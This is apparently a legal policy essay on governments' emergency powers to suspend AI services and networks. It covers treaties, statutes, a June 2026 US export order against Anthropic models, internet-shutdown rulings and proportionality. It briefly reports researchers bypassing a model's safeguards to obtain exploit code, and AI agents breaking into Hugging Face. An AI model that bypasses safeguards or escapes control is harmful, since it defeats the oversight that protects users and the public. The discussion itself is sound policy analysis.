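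The single authorised channel in Truby's second article, as the Centre for International Law summarises it, is hard to reconcile with Buchanan and Keohane's standard, under which an institution earns trust partly because journalists, scientists and campaigners can gather their own information and contradict it. Unofficial sources also proved useful during SARS, when the WHO would have lost weeks if it had been able to listen only to the Chinese government. States could avoid the problem by having one office issue instructions, or negotiate with an escaped system, while letting anyone send in reports or publish evidence that the office was wrong.

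### Whether universal membership makes abuse easier to contest

Defenders of a UN role can argue that abuse of emergency powers is easier to fight in the UN than in a group like the G7, while conceding that UN bodies have abused them. Every state is a UN member, so the victims' governments can speak, demand records, propose new rules and cite the Charter against the people in charge. If a G7 decision cut off hospitals in Ghana, Ghana could not put the matter on the G7's agenda because it is not a member.

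The history supports part of this reply. Brazil, India and Pakistan could object in an open Security Council debate in 2004, and the WHO's members, rather than its staff, decided which of its new powers to make permanent. But the three objectors lost, and the decisive challenges in the other cases came from outside the UN. A European court forced the change in the sanctions lists, with support from campaigners, lawyers and a group of sympathetic states, and a regional assembly launched the swine flu inquiry. None of these challengers had universal membership, and the court succeeded partly because it did not answer to the Security Council.

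The UN's universal membership is most useful before an emergency, when states that expect to be subject to emergency measures can insist on published reasons, named advisers and an end date. Once a measure is in force, the people it harms will more often need a judge in the country where it is carried out.

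## Emergency powers over digital systems and their legal basis

A judge reviewing an emergency measure has to compare it with a law. For digital systems, the relevant laws cover telephones, sanctions, civil defence, online platforms and exports, and few mention AI.

An emergency power is temporary authority to do something in an emergency that the law would not otherwise allow. A regulator that recalls a faulty toaster uses an ordinary power, even if it acts quickly. Governments can sometimes get the same result with either kind of power. When the United States forced Anthropic's newest models offline in June 2026, it used an export law that applies at all times, without declaring an emergency.

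### Six kinds of power

| What the power does | Who holds the switch | Who else is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts or slows networks | Telecom operators | Everyone who needs the line, including ambulance crews, and countries whose traffic passes through |
| Blocks content | Internet providers, platforms, search engines | People who read or post lawful material on the same site |
| Suspends or restricts an AI service | The developer or the cloud company that hosts the model | Customers in every country |
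| Switches off or takes over computing facilities | The data centre's owner | Unrelated tenants of the same building, such as banks |
| Compels information | Whoever keeps the logs, usually the developer | People whose conversations are in the logs |
| Restricts who may use a model | The developer, if it can check who its users are | The excluded group, and everyone else if checks are impossible |

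The people who can shut off a digital system usually work for a private company, so a government needs someone within its own jurisdiction who will obey its order. The effects can spread beyond that jurisdiction. In February 2008, Pakistan ordered its internet providers to block YouTube. One provider did so by announcing a false route to the site, which spread to networks abroad and made YouTube unreachable in much of the world for about two hours.

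The power to compel developers to disclose information harms bystanders the least and would often be the most useful, because a government that cannot see a developer's logs may not know which service to suspend. But a popular chatbot's logs are full of users' medical questions and marital troubles, and a minister could demand them on the pretext of investigating a fault.

### What legality requires

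Under the principle of legality, a measure must rest on a clear, public law made in advance. The law must name who decides, state what must have happened before that person may act, and limit what they may do. A statute that let "the competent authorities" take "all appropriate measures" in a "digital crisis" would meet none of these requirements. A statute that let the energy minister order grid operators to disconnect an automated control system for up to 48 hours after it had blacked out 100,000 homes would meet them all, though a particular order under it might still be unwise.

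Governments have lost court cases because they had no legal basis for restricting digital systems. Togo shut down the internet during protests in September 2017 and later defended the shutdown on national security grounds. It could not point to any national law authorising the shutdown, and in June 2020 the ECOWAS Court of Justice, West Africa's regional court, found that Togo had violated freedom of expression.

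Legality requires that people be able to find out that the power exists and when the government may use it. The government does not have to publish all its evidence. For example, officials may have good reason to hide how thieves copied a model.

### Limitation and derogation

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty with more than 170 parties, requires states to have a basis in law for restricting the rights it protects. It protects privacy and the freedom to seek, receive and impart information across borders, and allows states to restrict these rights in two ways.

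States can use ordinary limitation at any time, without declaring an emergency. Under Article 19, a state may restrict expression if the restriction is provided for by law and is necessary to protect other people's rights, national security, public order, public health or morals. To count as necessary, a restriction must also be proportionate. A court order to take down instructions for making a nerve agent would be a typical example.

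Derogation is the temporary suspension of certain rights. Article 4 allows it only in a public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation", and the state must officially proclaim the emergency. Each measure must go no further than the situation strictly requires and must not discriminate solely on grounds such as race, sex or religion. Some rights, including the right to life and the right not to be tortured, can never be suspended. A government that shut down mobile networks and left people unable to call ambulances therefore could not use a derogation to excuse deaths for which it was responsible.

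The Human Rights Committee, the 18 experts who monitor the treaty, explained in its General Comment 29 of 2001 that not every disaster qualifies under Article 4. Even after a natural catastrophe or a major industrial accident, the Committee thinks ordinary limits on rights such as movement and assembly will generally be enough. The Siracusa Principles, which a group of legal experts drew up in 1984, are more specific, though they do not bind states. Under them, the danger must affect the whole population and threaten people's physical safety, the state's independence or territory, or the basic functioning of institutions that protect rights.

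Many AI emergencies would not threaten the life of the nation, though they can still exceed a small country's capacity to cope. Most of the measures in Truby's playbook, such as switching a power station to manual control, don't restrict anyone's rights anyway.

The Siracusa Principles also require an actual or imminent danger, and do not allow measures based merely on fear of a potential one. This need not conflict with Truby's wish to act when officials only suspect that AI is involved. If hospitals and payments are failing across the country, the danger is actual even though its cause is uncertain. A state would find it much harder to justify derogating because of an unreleased model that might help somebody build a weapon.

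A state that derogates must immediately tell the other parties, through the UN Secretary-General, which provisions it has suspended and why, and tell them again when it stops. The UN therefore already keeps a register of emergency measures, but relies on governments to report them. In April 2020 the Human Rights Committee complained that several states had suspended rights because of COVID-19 without giving this notice.

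The Covenant offers less protection across borders. The United States is a party but has long held that the treaty protects only people on its territory, and China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. A doctor in Nairobi who loses an AI service because of a US government order could argue that the order restricts her freedom to receive information, but she would struggle to find a court that would hear her case.

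### Two American statutes

Section 606 of the US telecommunications code is the law Americans most often call an internet kill switch. It has its roots in the Radio Act of 1912, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law at the University of Pennsylvania. Woodrow Wilson used that act in the First World War to put all radio stations under the Navy (*Does the Communications Act of 1934 contain a hidden Internet kill switch?*).

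Section 606 of the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications* gives the president different powers over radio and wire communication. A president who proclaims a disaster, a national emergency or a "state of public peril" may close radio stations or let the government take them over. To close "any facility or station for wire communication", the president must proclaim a state or threat of war. The government must compensate the owner of any facility it takes over. A person who wilfully disobeys faces up to a year in prison, but a company faces a fine of only $5,000 unless it meant to harm the United States or help a foreign nation.

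These triggers are almost the reverse of what an AI emergency would require. A president would have a weak case for closing cables or data centres over a runaway commercial model, because it is not a war. But a proclamation of disaster would be enough to close the radio stations that Truby wants governments to use for authenticated warnings.

It is unclear whether the section covers the internet. Jessica Rosenworcel of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) noted that nobody had directly applied it to the internet, but quoted a broad reading of it from a 2010 Senate report, according to Next TV's *Rosenworcel Warns of Potential Presidential Ability to Shut Down the Internet*. The article on the hidden kill switch suggests that the FCC may have accidentally strengthened the broad reading. When the commission claimed authority over the internet to make providers treat all traffic equally,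 it might also have brought the internet under the president's war powers.

*No Congressional Approval Needed* (JURIST, 2025), by a telecommunications lawyer, objects that the act defines neither "war" nor "national emergency", so almost any president could find a reason to use it. That is a serious failure of legality. The U.S. Code lists an order on the use and control of radio stations dated 10 December 1941, three days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, so the commentary goes too far in saying that no president has ever invoked these powers. The section lets Congress end the powers over wire communication by a resolution that does not need the president's signature, but this check may not work because the Supreme Court struck down a similar device in 1983.

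The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) has a narrower trigger. The president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States, according to the U.S. Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers*. The president can then block or regulate dealings in which foreigners have an interest. These powers could cover an American cloud company that hosts a dangerous Chinese model. They are a much poorer fit for an American model that escapes from an American laboratory, because that threat originates inside the United States.

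IEEPA also exempts "information or informational materials" in any format, according to the U.S. Code. Federal judges relied partly on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked an attempt to ban TikTok. The exemption may also cover an AI model's answers. The Supreme Court has since read the act narrowly in a case about tariffs. It held on 20 February 2026 that the power to "regulate" importation does not include a power to impose tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A president who used IEEPA to shut down an AI service would have to expect similar scrutiny.

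### British and European powers

The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 has a better trigger for emergency powers than either American statute. It defines an emergency as an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to its security. Under the act, damage to welfare can include disruption to supplies of money or energy, to communications and to health services. A failing AI model could therefore meet the definition as written. The monarch makes emergency regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if arranging for the monarch to do so would cause serious delay.

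The act places far fewer limits on what the regulations may contain. They can do almost anything that an act of Parliament could do, including requisitioning property and banning specified activities, so they could put a data centre in Slough under government control. They cannot amend the Human Rights Act, and whoever makes them must declare that they are compatible with the rights that act protects. Nothing in the emergency powers act requires ministers to consider the effects on users abroad, such as a hospital in Ghana that relies on the same data centre. The government did not use these powers even during the COVID-19 pandemic, when it relied on public health law and a new act instead.

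Article 36 of the EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, has a broad trigger and mild powers. It defines a crisis as extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. The European Commission can act only if a board of national regulators recommends it. The Commission may then require very large online platforms and search engines (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to assess whether their services contribute to the threat and to take measures against it.

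Article 36 itself contains several safeguards. The Commission must publish its decision, and the measures must be strictly necessary and last for a limited period. Most unusually, the company chooses which measures to take. This makes it hard for the Commission to use a crisis as a pretext for removing a particular article or silencing a critic, but it also means the Commission cannot simply order a service to stop. Article 36 covers an AI model only if the model is part of a large platform or search engine.

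The Commission's powers under the AI Act fit a failing model better. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and require a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of these powers requires a declared emergency. They apply to the EU market, so a recall would not by itself cut off customers in Ghana. The procedure may be too slow for a fault that spreads within hours, since the Commission would normally ask for information and evaluate the model before acting.

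### The right to disconnect

States also have a right under international law to interrupt communications, which they have claimed in some form since the first telegraph treaty of 1865. Under Article 34 of the Constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a state may cut off private telecommunications that appear dangerous to its security or contrary to its laws, public order or decency. It must follow its national law in doing so. Article 35 allows a state to suspend all international service, or only certain connections or kinds of traffic, if it immediately notifies the other members through the ITU's Secretary-General.

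Article 35 states no trigger. That would be a grave defect in a national statute by the standards of legality, but a government uses Article 35 to answer other governments that complain about a lost connection. It gives a minister no authority over a telecom company at home. If Kenya blocked an AI service in Virginia, it could cite the ITU Constitution in response to an American protest, but it would need authority under its own law to order Kenyan networks to do so. Both articles leave the choice to each state, whereas under Article 41 of the UN Charter the Security Council can order every state to interrupt communications.

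### The American order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

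At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reports that, "until further notice", the company would need a licence to export either model anywhere in the world or to provide it to any foreign person, wherever that person was. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it suspended the service worldwide.

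Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that the letter's stated reason was a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern would obtain the models. The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that the bypass could make Fable work as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor, and later reported that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same exploit code.

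#### The legal basis

The letter cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence, if its goods might reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

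To rely on these provisions, the government had to treat use of a model as an export, which was new. Fable's users send questions and receive answers, but never see the model's weights or source code. The department had said in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export control. The bill would have been unnecessary if the law already covered remote access.

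The government could have replied that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology, since a foreign laboratory can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own system on the answers (distillation). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations do not count giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. The government could also have argued that some answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build cyber weapons. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not single out dangerous answers.

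The geographical scope is harder to defend. A regulation about military intelligence in listed countries such as China and Russia became the basis for a ban on a nurse in Canada. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

The department has regularly sent private letters of this kind to chip companies about particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letters take effect at once and without public consultation. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export bureau, told Congress in July that no interagency review had taken place and none was required, S&P Global (2026) reports. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, had already asked whether the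 2018 act required public notice and interagency consultation before the department controlled an emerging technology. They also asked who could restore access and by what criteria.

The order met some requirements of legality, since it had a public statute behind it and a named decision-maker. It did badly on the trigger, which the department stretched from certain military users to all foreigners, and on limits, because it applied "until further notice" with no end date. Most of the people it affected could not read it until Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June.

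#### The effects abroad

Allied countries lost some of their ability to defend against cyberattacks, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Kerry's Brookings commentary, which calls the cut-off an embargo, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technological sovereignty, called it "another wake-up call" for Europe. The embargo label is slightly loose, because an embargo normally targets a particular country and this order covered all of them. Kerry, who was acting commerce secretary when Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance appeared in 2013, compares the damage to trust with what followed those leaks.

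Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order should not be read as a deliberate kill switch against Europe. That seems right, since American users lost access too. But European users had no more say in the order than if they had been its target, and Americans regained access first. On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. At the G7 summit earlier that month, Lutnick had proposed privileged access for "trusted partners", according to CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor*.

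#### How it ended

Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked more harmless requests. It promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to impose the requirement again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's letter included no criteria for reimposing it and no provision for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

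No court has ruled on the department's reading of the law. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented the company. Even without a ruling, the threat of another letter may be enough to make companies cooperate. Kessler told Congress that developers now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the government's voluntary scheme for reviewing new models. The executive order that set up that scheme, signed ten days before the letter, expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing.

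### Old statutes or new ones

Hardly any of the order's critics oppose governments having the power to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic says that governments should have this power under a fair and transparent statutory process. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, agrees in *Trump Admin Blocks Anthropic's Latest AI Model* that the government must be able to block a model in extraordinary situations, but he wants clear rules to keep impulse and political favouritism out of such decisions.

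That worry has some basis. Earlier in 2026 the government had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from dealing with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the official record behind those actions "slim". The judge, Rita Lin, ruled in August that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

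The advantage of stretching an old statute is that it already exists when the emergency comes. But nobody can tell in advance how far it reaches, and a court may strike down an order made under it mid-crisis. A new statute could resolve both problems, but it could also make a shutdown easier to order. A minister who has a law written for such emergencies no longer needs to persuade sceptical lawyers that an older one applies, and a new office with the power to suspend services will have staff whose job is to consider using it.

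American experience only partly supports this fear. Section 606 is broad and alarming, yet presidents have hardly used it since the Second World War. The Export Control Reform Act does not mention shutting down AI services, but the government used it for that purpose within three days of a model's release. One likely reason for the difference is that section 606 requires a public proclamation, while the export rules required only a letter. Two statutes are limited evidence, but they suggest that governments are more likely to use a power, whatever its age, when they can invoke it easily and without much publicity.

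Some bills before Congress would add such powers. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department clear authority over remote access, which the department assumed in June that it already had. *The strongest AI bills yet*, which the news site Transformer published in December 2026, describes three broader proposals, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, which could leave companies unsure what would trigger a block. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which is closer to licensing than to an emergency power. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would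 take 18 months to start.

An earlier bill, the Office of Rep. Eshoo's *Preventing Unwarranted Communications Shutdowns Act*, would instead have added safeguards to section 606, while accepting that a president might one day need the power.

Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, was one of the four members who questioned the order against Anthropic in June. By August, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, his website carried an article titled *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026). Questioning the order is compatible with supporting a kill switch if the law that creates the switch also specifies who may use it, on what evidence and against whom.

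Governments can also use an old statute more openly. In November 2026 the Commerce Department published an industry-wide rule restricting data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule took effect three days after the department filed it for public inspection, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It controls the chips inside the data centres, so it does not depend on the doubtful claim that using a model is an export. A three-day delay would be too long for a model that was spreading by the hour. But the June order concerned a model that had already been on sale for three days, and the department never explained publicly why the order could not wait another three days.

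## Necessity and proportionality of emergency measures

An emergency order can have a sound legal basis and still do more harm than the danger would have done. Courts guard against this with the principle of proportionality, which requires a measure to be effective, to be no harsher than necessary, and to do no more harm than good.

### The four steps

In a 2020 case about Kashmir, the Supreme Court of India (2020) set out a version of the test that draws on German constitutional law. It has four steps:

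1. Legitimate aim: the measure must serve a goal that can justify restricting a right.
2. Suitability: the measure must actually help to achieve that goal.
3. Necessity: there must be no less restrictive measure that would be equally effective.
4. Balance: the harm to the people whose rights it restricts must not be out of proportion to the benefit.

The internet shutdowns that several governments impose to stop cheating in school exams show how the steps work. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), the yearly report of the digital rights group Access Now and its coalition, records that Iraq did this in six exam periods in 2025, with 36 nationwide disruptions. Fair exams are a legitimate aim, and a shutdown is probably suitable, since it stops candidates from receiving leaked answers on their phones. But it isn't necessary, because invigilators could collect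 the phones at the door. It also fails the balancing step, because a whole country loses messaging and online payments to prevent cheating by some students. According to Access Now's *#NoExamShutdown* (2026), governments in the Middle East and North Africa were still imposing these shutdowns this year.

Most cases are harder, and courts disagree about how to compare measures at the necessity step. Under the German approach, a milder alternative counts only if it is equally effective. Milder measures usually work somewhat less well, so almost any measure can pass this step, which leaves the real decision to the balancing step. Canadian courts instead require the government to restrict the right as little as possible. Taken strictly, that would rule out a measure whenever a slightly milder one existed, even if the milder one worked much less well.

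The legal scholar David Bilchitz proposed a compromise, which the Indian court discussed with approval. Judges would list the feasible alternatives and keep those that achieve the aim "in a real and substantial manner". They would then compare how each affects people's rights and decide which is best overall. This dispute matters for AI because restricting part of a service will nearly always be less intrusive than switching it off, but also a little less effective.

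### The record of internet shutdowns

Governments have restricted digital systems in emergencies mostly by shutting down the internet or blocking popular services. Rosson and Anthonio count at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar and India accounted for just over half of the 2025 total. Armed conflict triggered 125 of that year's shutdowns, and protests or political instability triggered 64. Another 12 were connected with elections and 11 with exams.

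Most shutdowns are short. The Internet Society, a non-profit that keeps a separate and smaller count, recorded 916 between 2019 and 2025, of which 70.8 per cent lasted a day or less (*Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019–2025*). But some have no end date. Access Now's coalition found that 75 shutdowns continued from 2025 into 2026, and *Deliberately forgotten* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reports that indefinite shutdowns are increasing each year.

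Governments often give no reason for shutting down the internet. Outside India, where the law requires authorities to publish shutdown orders, they publicly acknowledged only a third of the shutdowns during protests in 2025. When they did give a reason, it was usually national security or public safety. Access Now campaigns against all shutdowns, so its judgments about motives call for some caution. Its count of shutdowns is easier to trust because others can check the network measurements and news reports it relies on.

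There is little published evidence that shutdowns calm a crisis. Jan Rydzak studied protests in India in 2016 and found that violence escalated more from day to day when people were offline, while the effect on peaceful protest was inconsistent. Navid Hassanpour found that protests in Cairo spread to more places after Egypt cut off the internet in January 2011, possibly because people had to go outside to learn what was happening. Anita Gohdes found that the Syrian government killed more people during network outages.

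These studies can't fully separate cause from effect. Governments tend to cut networks when they expect violence or are about to commit it, so the violence that follows a shutdown might have been worse without one. Some shutdowns also have a more specific purpose. Pakistan has suspended mobile service during religious processions to stop bombers from setting off explosives by phone, which is at least a plausible way to prevent an attack. However, a government that restricts a right has to justify doing so, and citing "public safety" does not show that the restriction will make anyone safer.

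The harm from internet shutdowns is easier to see than the benefits, though estimates of it are rough. Shutdowns cost sub-Saharan Africa $1.5 billion in 2024, according to Techpoint Africa. The harm is not only financial. In January 2025, the authorities in the Democratic Republic of the Congo cut off the internet in Goma as rebels advanced on the city. A UN humanitarian official said that aid workers could do much less without it, when thousands of people had been injured.

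The UN and regional organisations tend to regard internet shutdowns as indiscriminate and disproportionate (Columbia Global Freedom of Expression, 2024). In 2016 the UN Human Rights Council condemned intentional disruption of online information in violation of human rights law (Internet Society, 2026). Courts have been less consistent about whether shutdowns are necessary and proportionate.

### Kashmir, Togo and RT France

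On the evening of 4 August 2019, the Indian government cut off mobile and fixed internet in Jammu and Kashmir, just before it revoked the state's special autonomy. The restrictions lasted 18 months, the longest shutdown in any democracy, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Between Security and Rights* (2026). However, people had slow mobile internet for much of that time. Anuradha Bhasin, the editor of the Kashmir Times, went to court because her paper could not publish its Srinagar edition for two months.

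The government told the Supreme Court that terrorists used the internet to recruit, raise money and spread propaganda, and that the region had suffered 71,038 incidents of terrorist violence since 1990. It also opposed restoring selected services, saying it lacked the technology. In its judgment of 10 January 2020, the court accepted the security concern but rejected the technical argument, because accepting it would have given the government "a free pass" to impose a complete blackout every time.

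The Supreme Court of India held that the constitution protects free speech and trade over the internet. It also held that officials may use only the least restrictive measure, and that the area and duration of a shutdown must match what the emergency requires. The court ruled out indefinite suspensions and ordered the government to publish its orders so that people could challenge them. It also required officials to consider immediately whether to restore hospital services, limited online banking and government websites.

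The court stated the proportionality test well but never decided whether the Kashmir shutdown met it. Instead, it told the government to review its own orders. *Jammu & Kashmir Internet Restrictions Cases* (Mukhopadhyay and Gupta, 2020) points out that the region's 12.5 million people therefore got no immediate relief. In May 2020, during the pandemic, the court heard a challenge to an order limiting mobile internet to 2G speeds, and again did not apply the test. It gave no remedy and referred the question to a special committee, according to the Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Covid-19 and the Indian Supreme Court’s refusal to lift internet restrictions*.

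In *Amnesty International Togo and Others v The Togolese Republic* (2020), the ECOWAS Court ruled against Togo over its 2017 internet shutdown. The government had argued that hate speech and incitement were spreading online and that it feared civil war. The judges thought this argument had merit, but Togo had no law that allowed the shutdown, so they did not consider whether it was proportionate or whether a milder measure would have worked.

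A more selective restriction probably would have been possible. The seven organisations and one journalist who sued said that Togo's government had ordered the two main operators to keep diplomatic and government services running while cutting off everyone else. If so, the government could already restrict access selectively in 2017 and used that ability to protect its own services.

The court awarded each of the eight applicants 2 million CFA francs, about $3,400, and told Togo to prevent a recurrence. The applicants had estimated the cost to the economy at $1.8 million. Rosson and Anthonio report that when protests broke out again in 2025, the authorities blocked several platforms and slowed the internet from 9 am to midnight every day for more than two months. The compensation was evidently too small to deter a government that feared for its survival.

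In the third judgment, by contrast, the EU General Court (2022) upheld a broadcasting ban. On 1 March 2022, five days after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council of the European Union banned several Russian state media outlets, including RT France, from broadcasting in the EU until 31 July. RT France argued that a complete ban was censorship and would drive it into liquidation, but the court ruled against it that July.

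The EU judges first checked whether the ban on RT France had a factual basis. The Russian state funded the channel through its parent organisation, and the EU had collected articles and broadcasts in which RT France presented the invasion of Ukraine as defensive. The judges found this evidence concrete, precise and consistent. They also emphasised that the ban was limited, because RT France could still do research and interviews in the EU and broadcast elsewhere. In their view, milder measures such as a warning banner would have been less effective.

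The ban's end date also mattered, because the Council had to adopt new acts to extend the ban and could do so only while both the aggression and the propaganda continued. RT France called the date artificial because the Council could keep renewing the ban. That objection looks stronger now that the EU has done so repeatedly. A company also may not survive a restriction that judges describe as temporary and reversible. RT France closed in 2023, although the ban was not the only cause, since France had frozen its accounts under a separate measure.

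An order to suspend one AI model would resemble the RT ban more than the Kashmir shutdown if it named the model, rested on evidence and had an end date. A government might still lose a court challenge to such an order. In the RT France case, the court gave the Council wide latitude because the case concerned foreign policy in wartime, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 132/22* (2022). The evidence against RT France was also public, while the case against an AI model could depend on the developer's private logs.

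Three Dutch internet providers challenged the EU's ban on Russian outlets because they had to enforce it. The EU's General Court dismissed their case on 26 March 2025 (Munch, *ECJ dismisses claims that Council decisions and regulations targeting Russian outlets*, 2025). The judges presumed that a neutral provider might have its own right to pass on information, but found the restriction justified (EU Law Live, *EU Sanctions against Disinformation and War Propaganda*, 2025). A cloud company that challenged an order to disconnect a customer's model would probably get the same result.

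Courts have been less accepting of shutdowns of whole networks. In 2022 the Calcutta High Court halted an eight-day shutdown that affected 24.3 million people, according to the Internet Society's *Landmark Ruling of Calcutta Court against Internet Shutdown*. *High Court Issues Ban on Internet Shutdowns by Government and Mobile Operators* (Sama, 2025) reports that in May 2025 the ECOWAS Court ruled against Senegal over its shutdowns, and Kenya's High Court issued temporary orders against further disruption. Kenya nevertheless blocked Telegram during that year's secondary school exams.

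### An invented payment failure

In this invented example, card payments are failing across a country, and officials think there is a 20% chance that an AI model used by the banks is responsible. If it is and nobody acts, the failures will do 10 units of harm, where a unit might be $10 million.

Officials can suspend the model completely or suspend only its autonomous functions, which let it block and reroute payments without human approval. Complete suspension would prevent 95 per cent of the harm but cause a loss of 3 units, because the banks also use the model to detect fraud and answer customers. Suspending only the autonomous functions would prevent 80 per cent of the harm and cause a loss of 0.5 units. If the model is not causing the harm, neither measure would prevent any of it.

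The expected benefit of full suspension is 0.2 × 10 × 0.95 = 1.9 units, which is less than its cost of 3. The expected benefit of the narrower measure is 0.2 × 10 × 0.8 = 1.6 units, which is more than three times its cost, so only the narrower measure is worth taking.

| Harm if nobody acts | Measure | Expected benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Full suspension | 1.9 | 3 | −1.1 |
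| 10 | Autonomous functions only | 1.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 50 | Full suspension | 9.5 | 3 | 6.5 |
| 50 | Autonomous functions only | 8 | 0.5 | 7.5 |

If the failures would do 50 units of harm, both measures have a net benefit at a probability of 0.2, but the narrower one's is larger. For any probability *p*, the net benefit is 47.5*p* − 3 for full suspension and 40*p* − 0.5 for the narrower measure, so full suspension is better only when *p* exceeds one third. With only 10 units of harm at stake, full suspension would never be better, even if officials were certain that the model was the cause.

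The 50-unit case also shows why the dispute over necessity matters. At a probability of 0.2, a government could defend full suspension under the German approach, because the narrower measure is not equally effective and the benefit of 9.5 units far exceeds the harm of 3. Under Bilchitz's approach the government would lose, because the narrower measure achieves most of the aim and is better overall. Bilchitz's approach seems preferable for AI services, since it doesn't let a small gain in effectiveness justify a large increase in harm.

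### What the sums leave out

The calculation puts a monetary value on every loss, though some losses can't be measured in money. A shutdown that silences a small minority might cost very little in lost business, so relying on this calculation would make the shutdown too easy to justify. Courts consider rights separately for this reason.

It also leaves out who bears the loss. Three units ($30 million) spread over three million bank customers come to $10 each, which most people would hardly notice. If the same loss falls on 300 small shops that have no other way to take payment, it comes to $100,000 each and many will close. A government could still suspend the model and compensate the shops, which would make the measure fairer without making it less effective.

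The estimates may be badly wrong, because nobody in the first hour of an emergency can tell a probability of 20 per cent from one of 10 or 40 per cent. The narrower measure is less sensitive to such errors. With 10 units of harm at stake, it is worth taking whenever the probability is above about 6 per cent, whereas full suspension requires a probability of more than 31 per cent. Officials who don't trust their estimates therefore have a reason to start with the narrower measure, provided that it prevents most of the harm.

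### Users in other countries

A government that counts only harm at home will choose drastic measures too often. Suppose that in the 50-unit case full suspension also does 2 units of harm to hospitals and businesses abroad, while the narrower measure does none there. Full suspension then does 5 units of harm in total, and is the better choice only if the probability exceeds 0.6. A government that ignored harm abroad would suspend the whole model at any probability above one third, so between one third and 0.6 it would suspend the whole model when it should suspend only part.

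Network shutdowns already affect people in other countries. When Cameroon shut down its internet in 2025, it also disrupted service in the Central African Republic, whose government had not made the decision. The US order of June 2026 against Anthropic's models had similar effects abroad, on a larger scale.

Governments answer to their own citizens, which can justify giving more weight to harm at home but hardly justifies ignoring harm to a patient abroad. Most governments also have a selfish reason to be careful, because their own hospitals use foreign services and they would want other governments to take the same care. That reason is weaker for the United States, which depends on few foreign AI systems.

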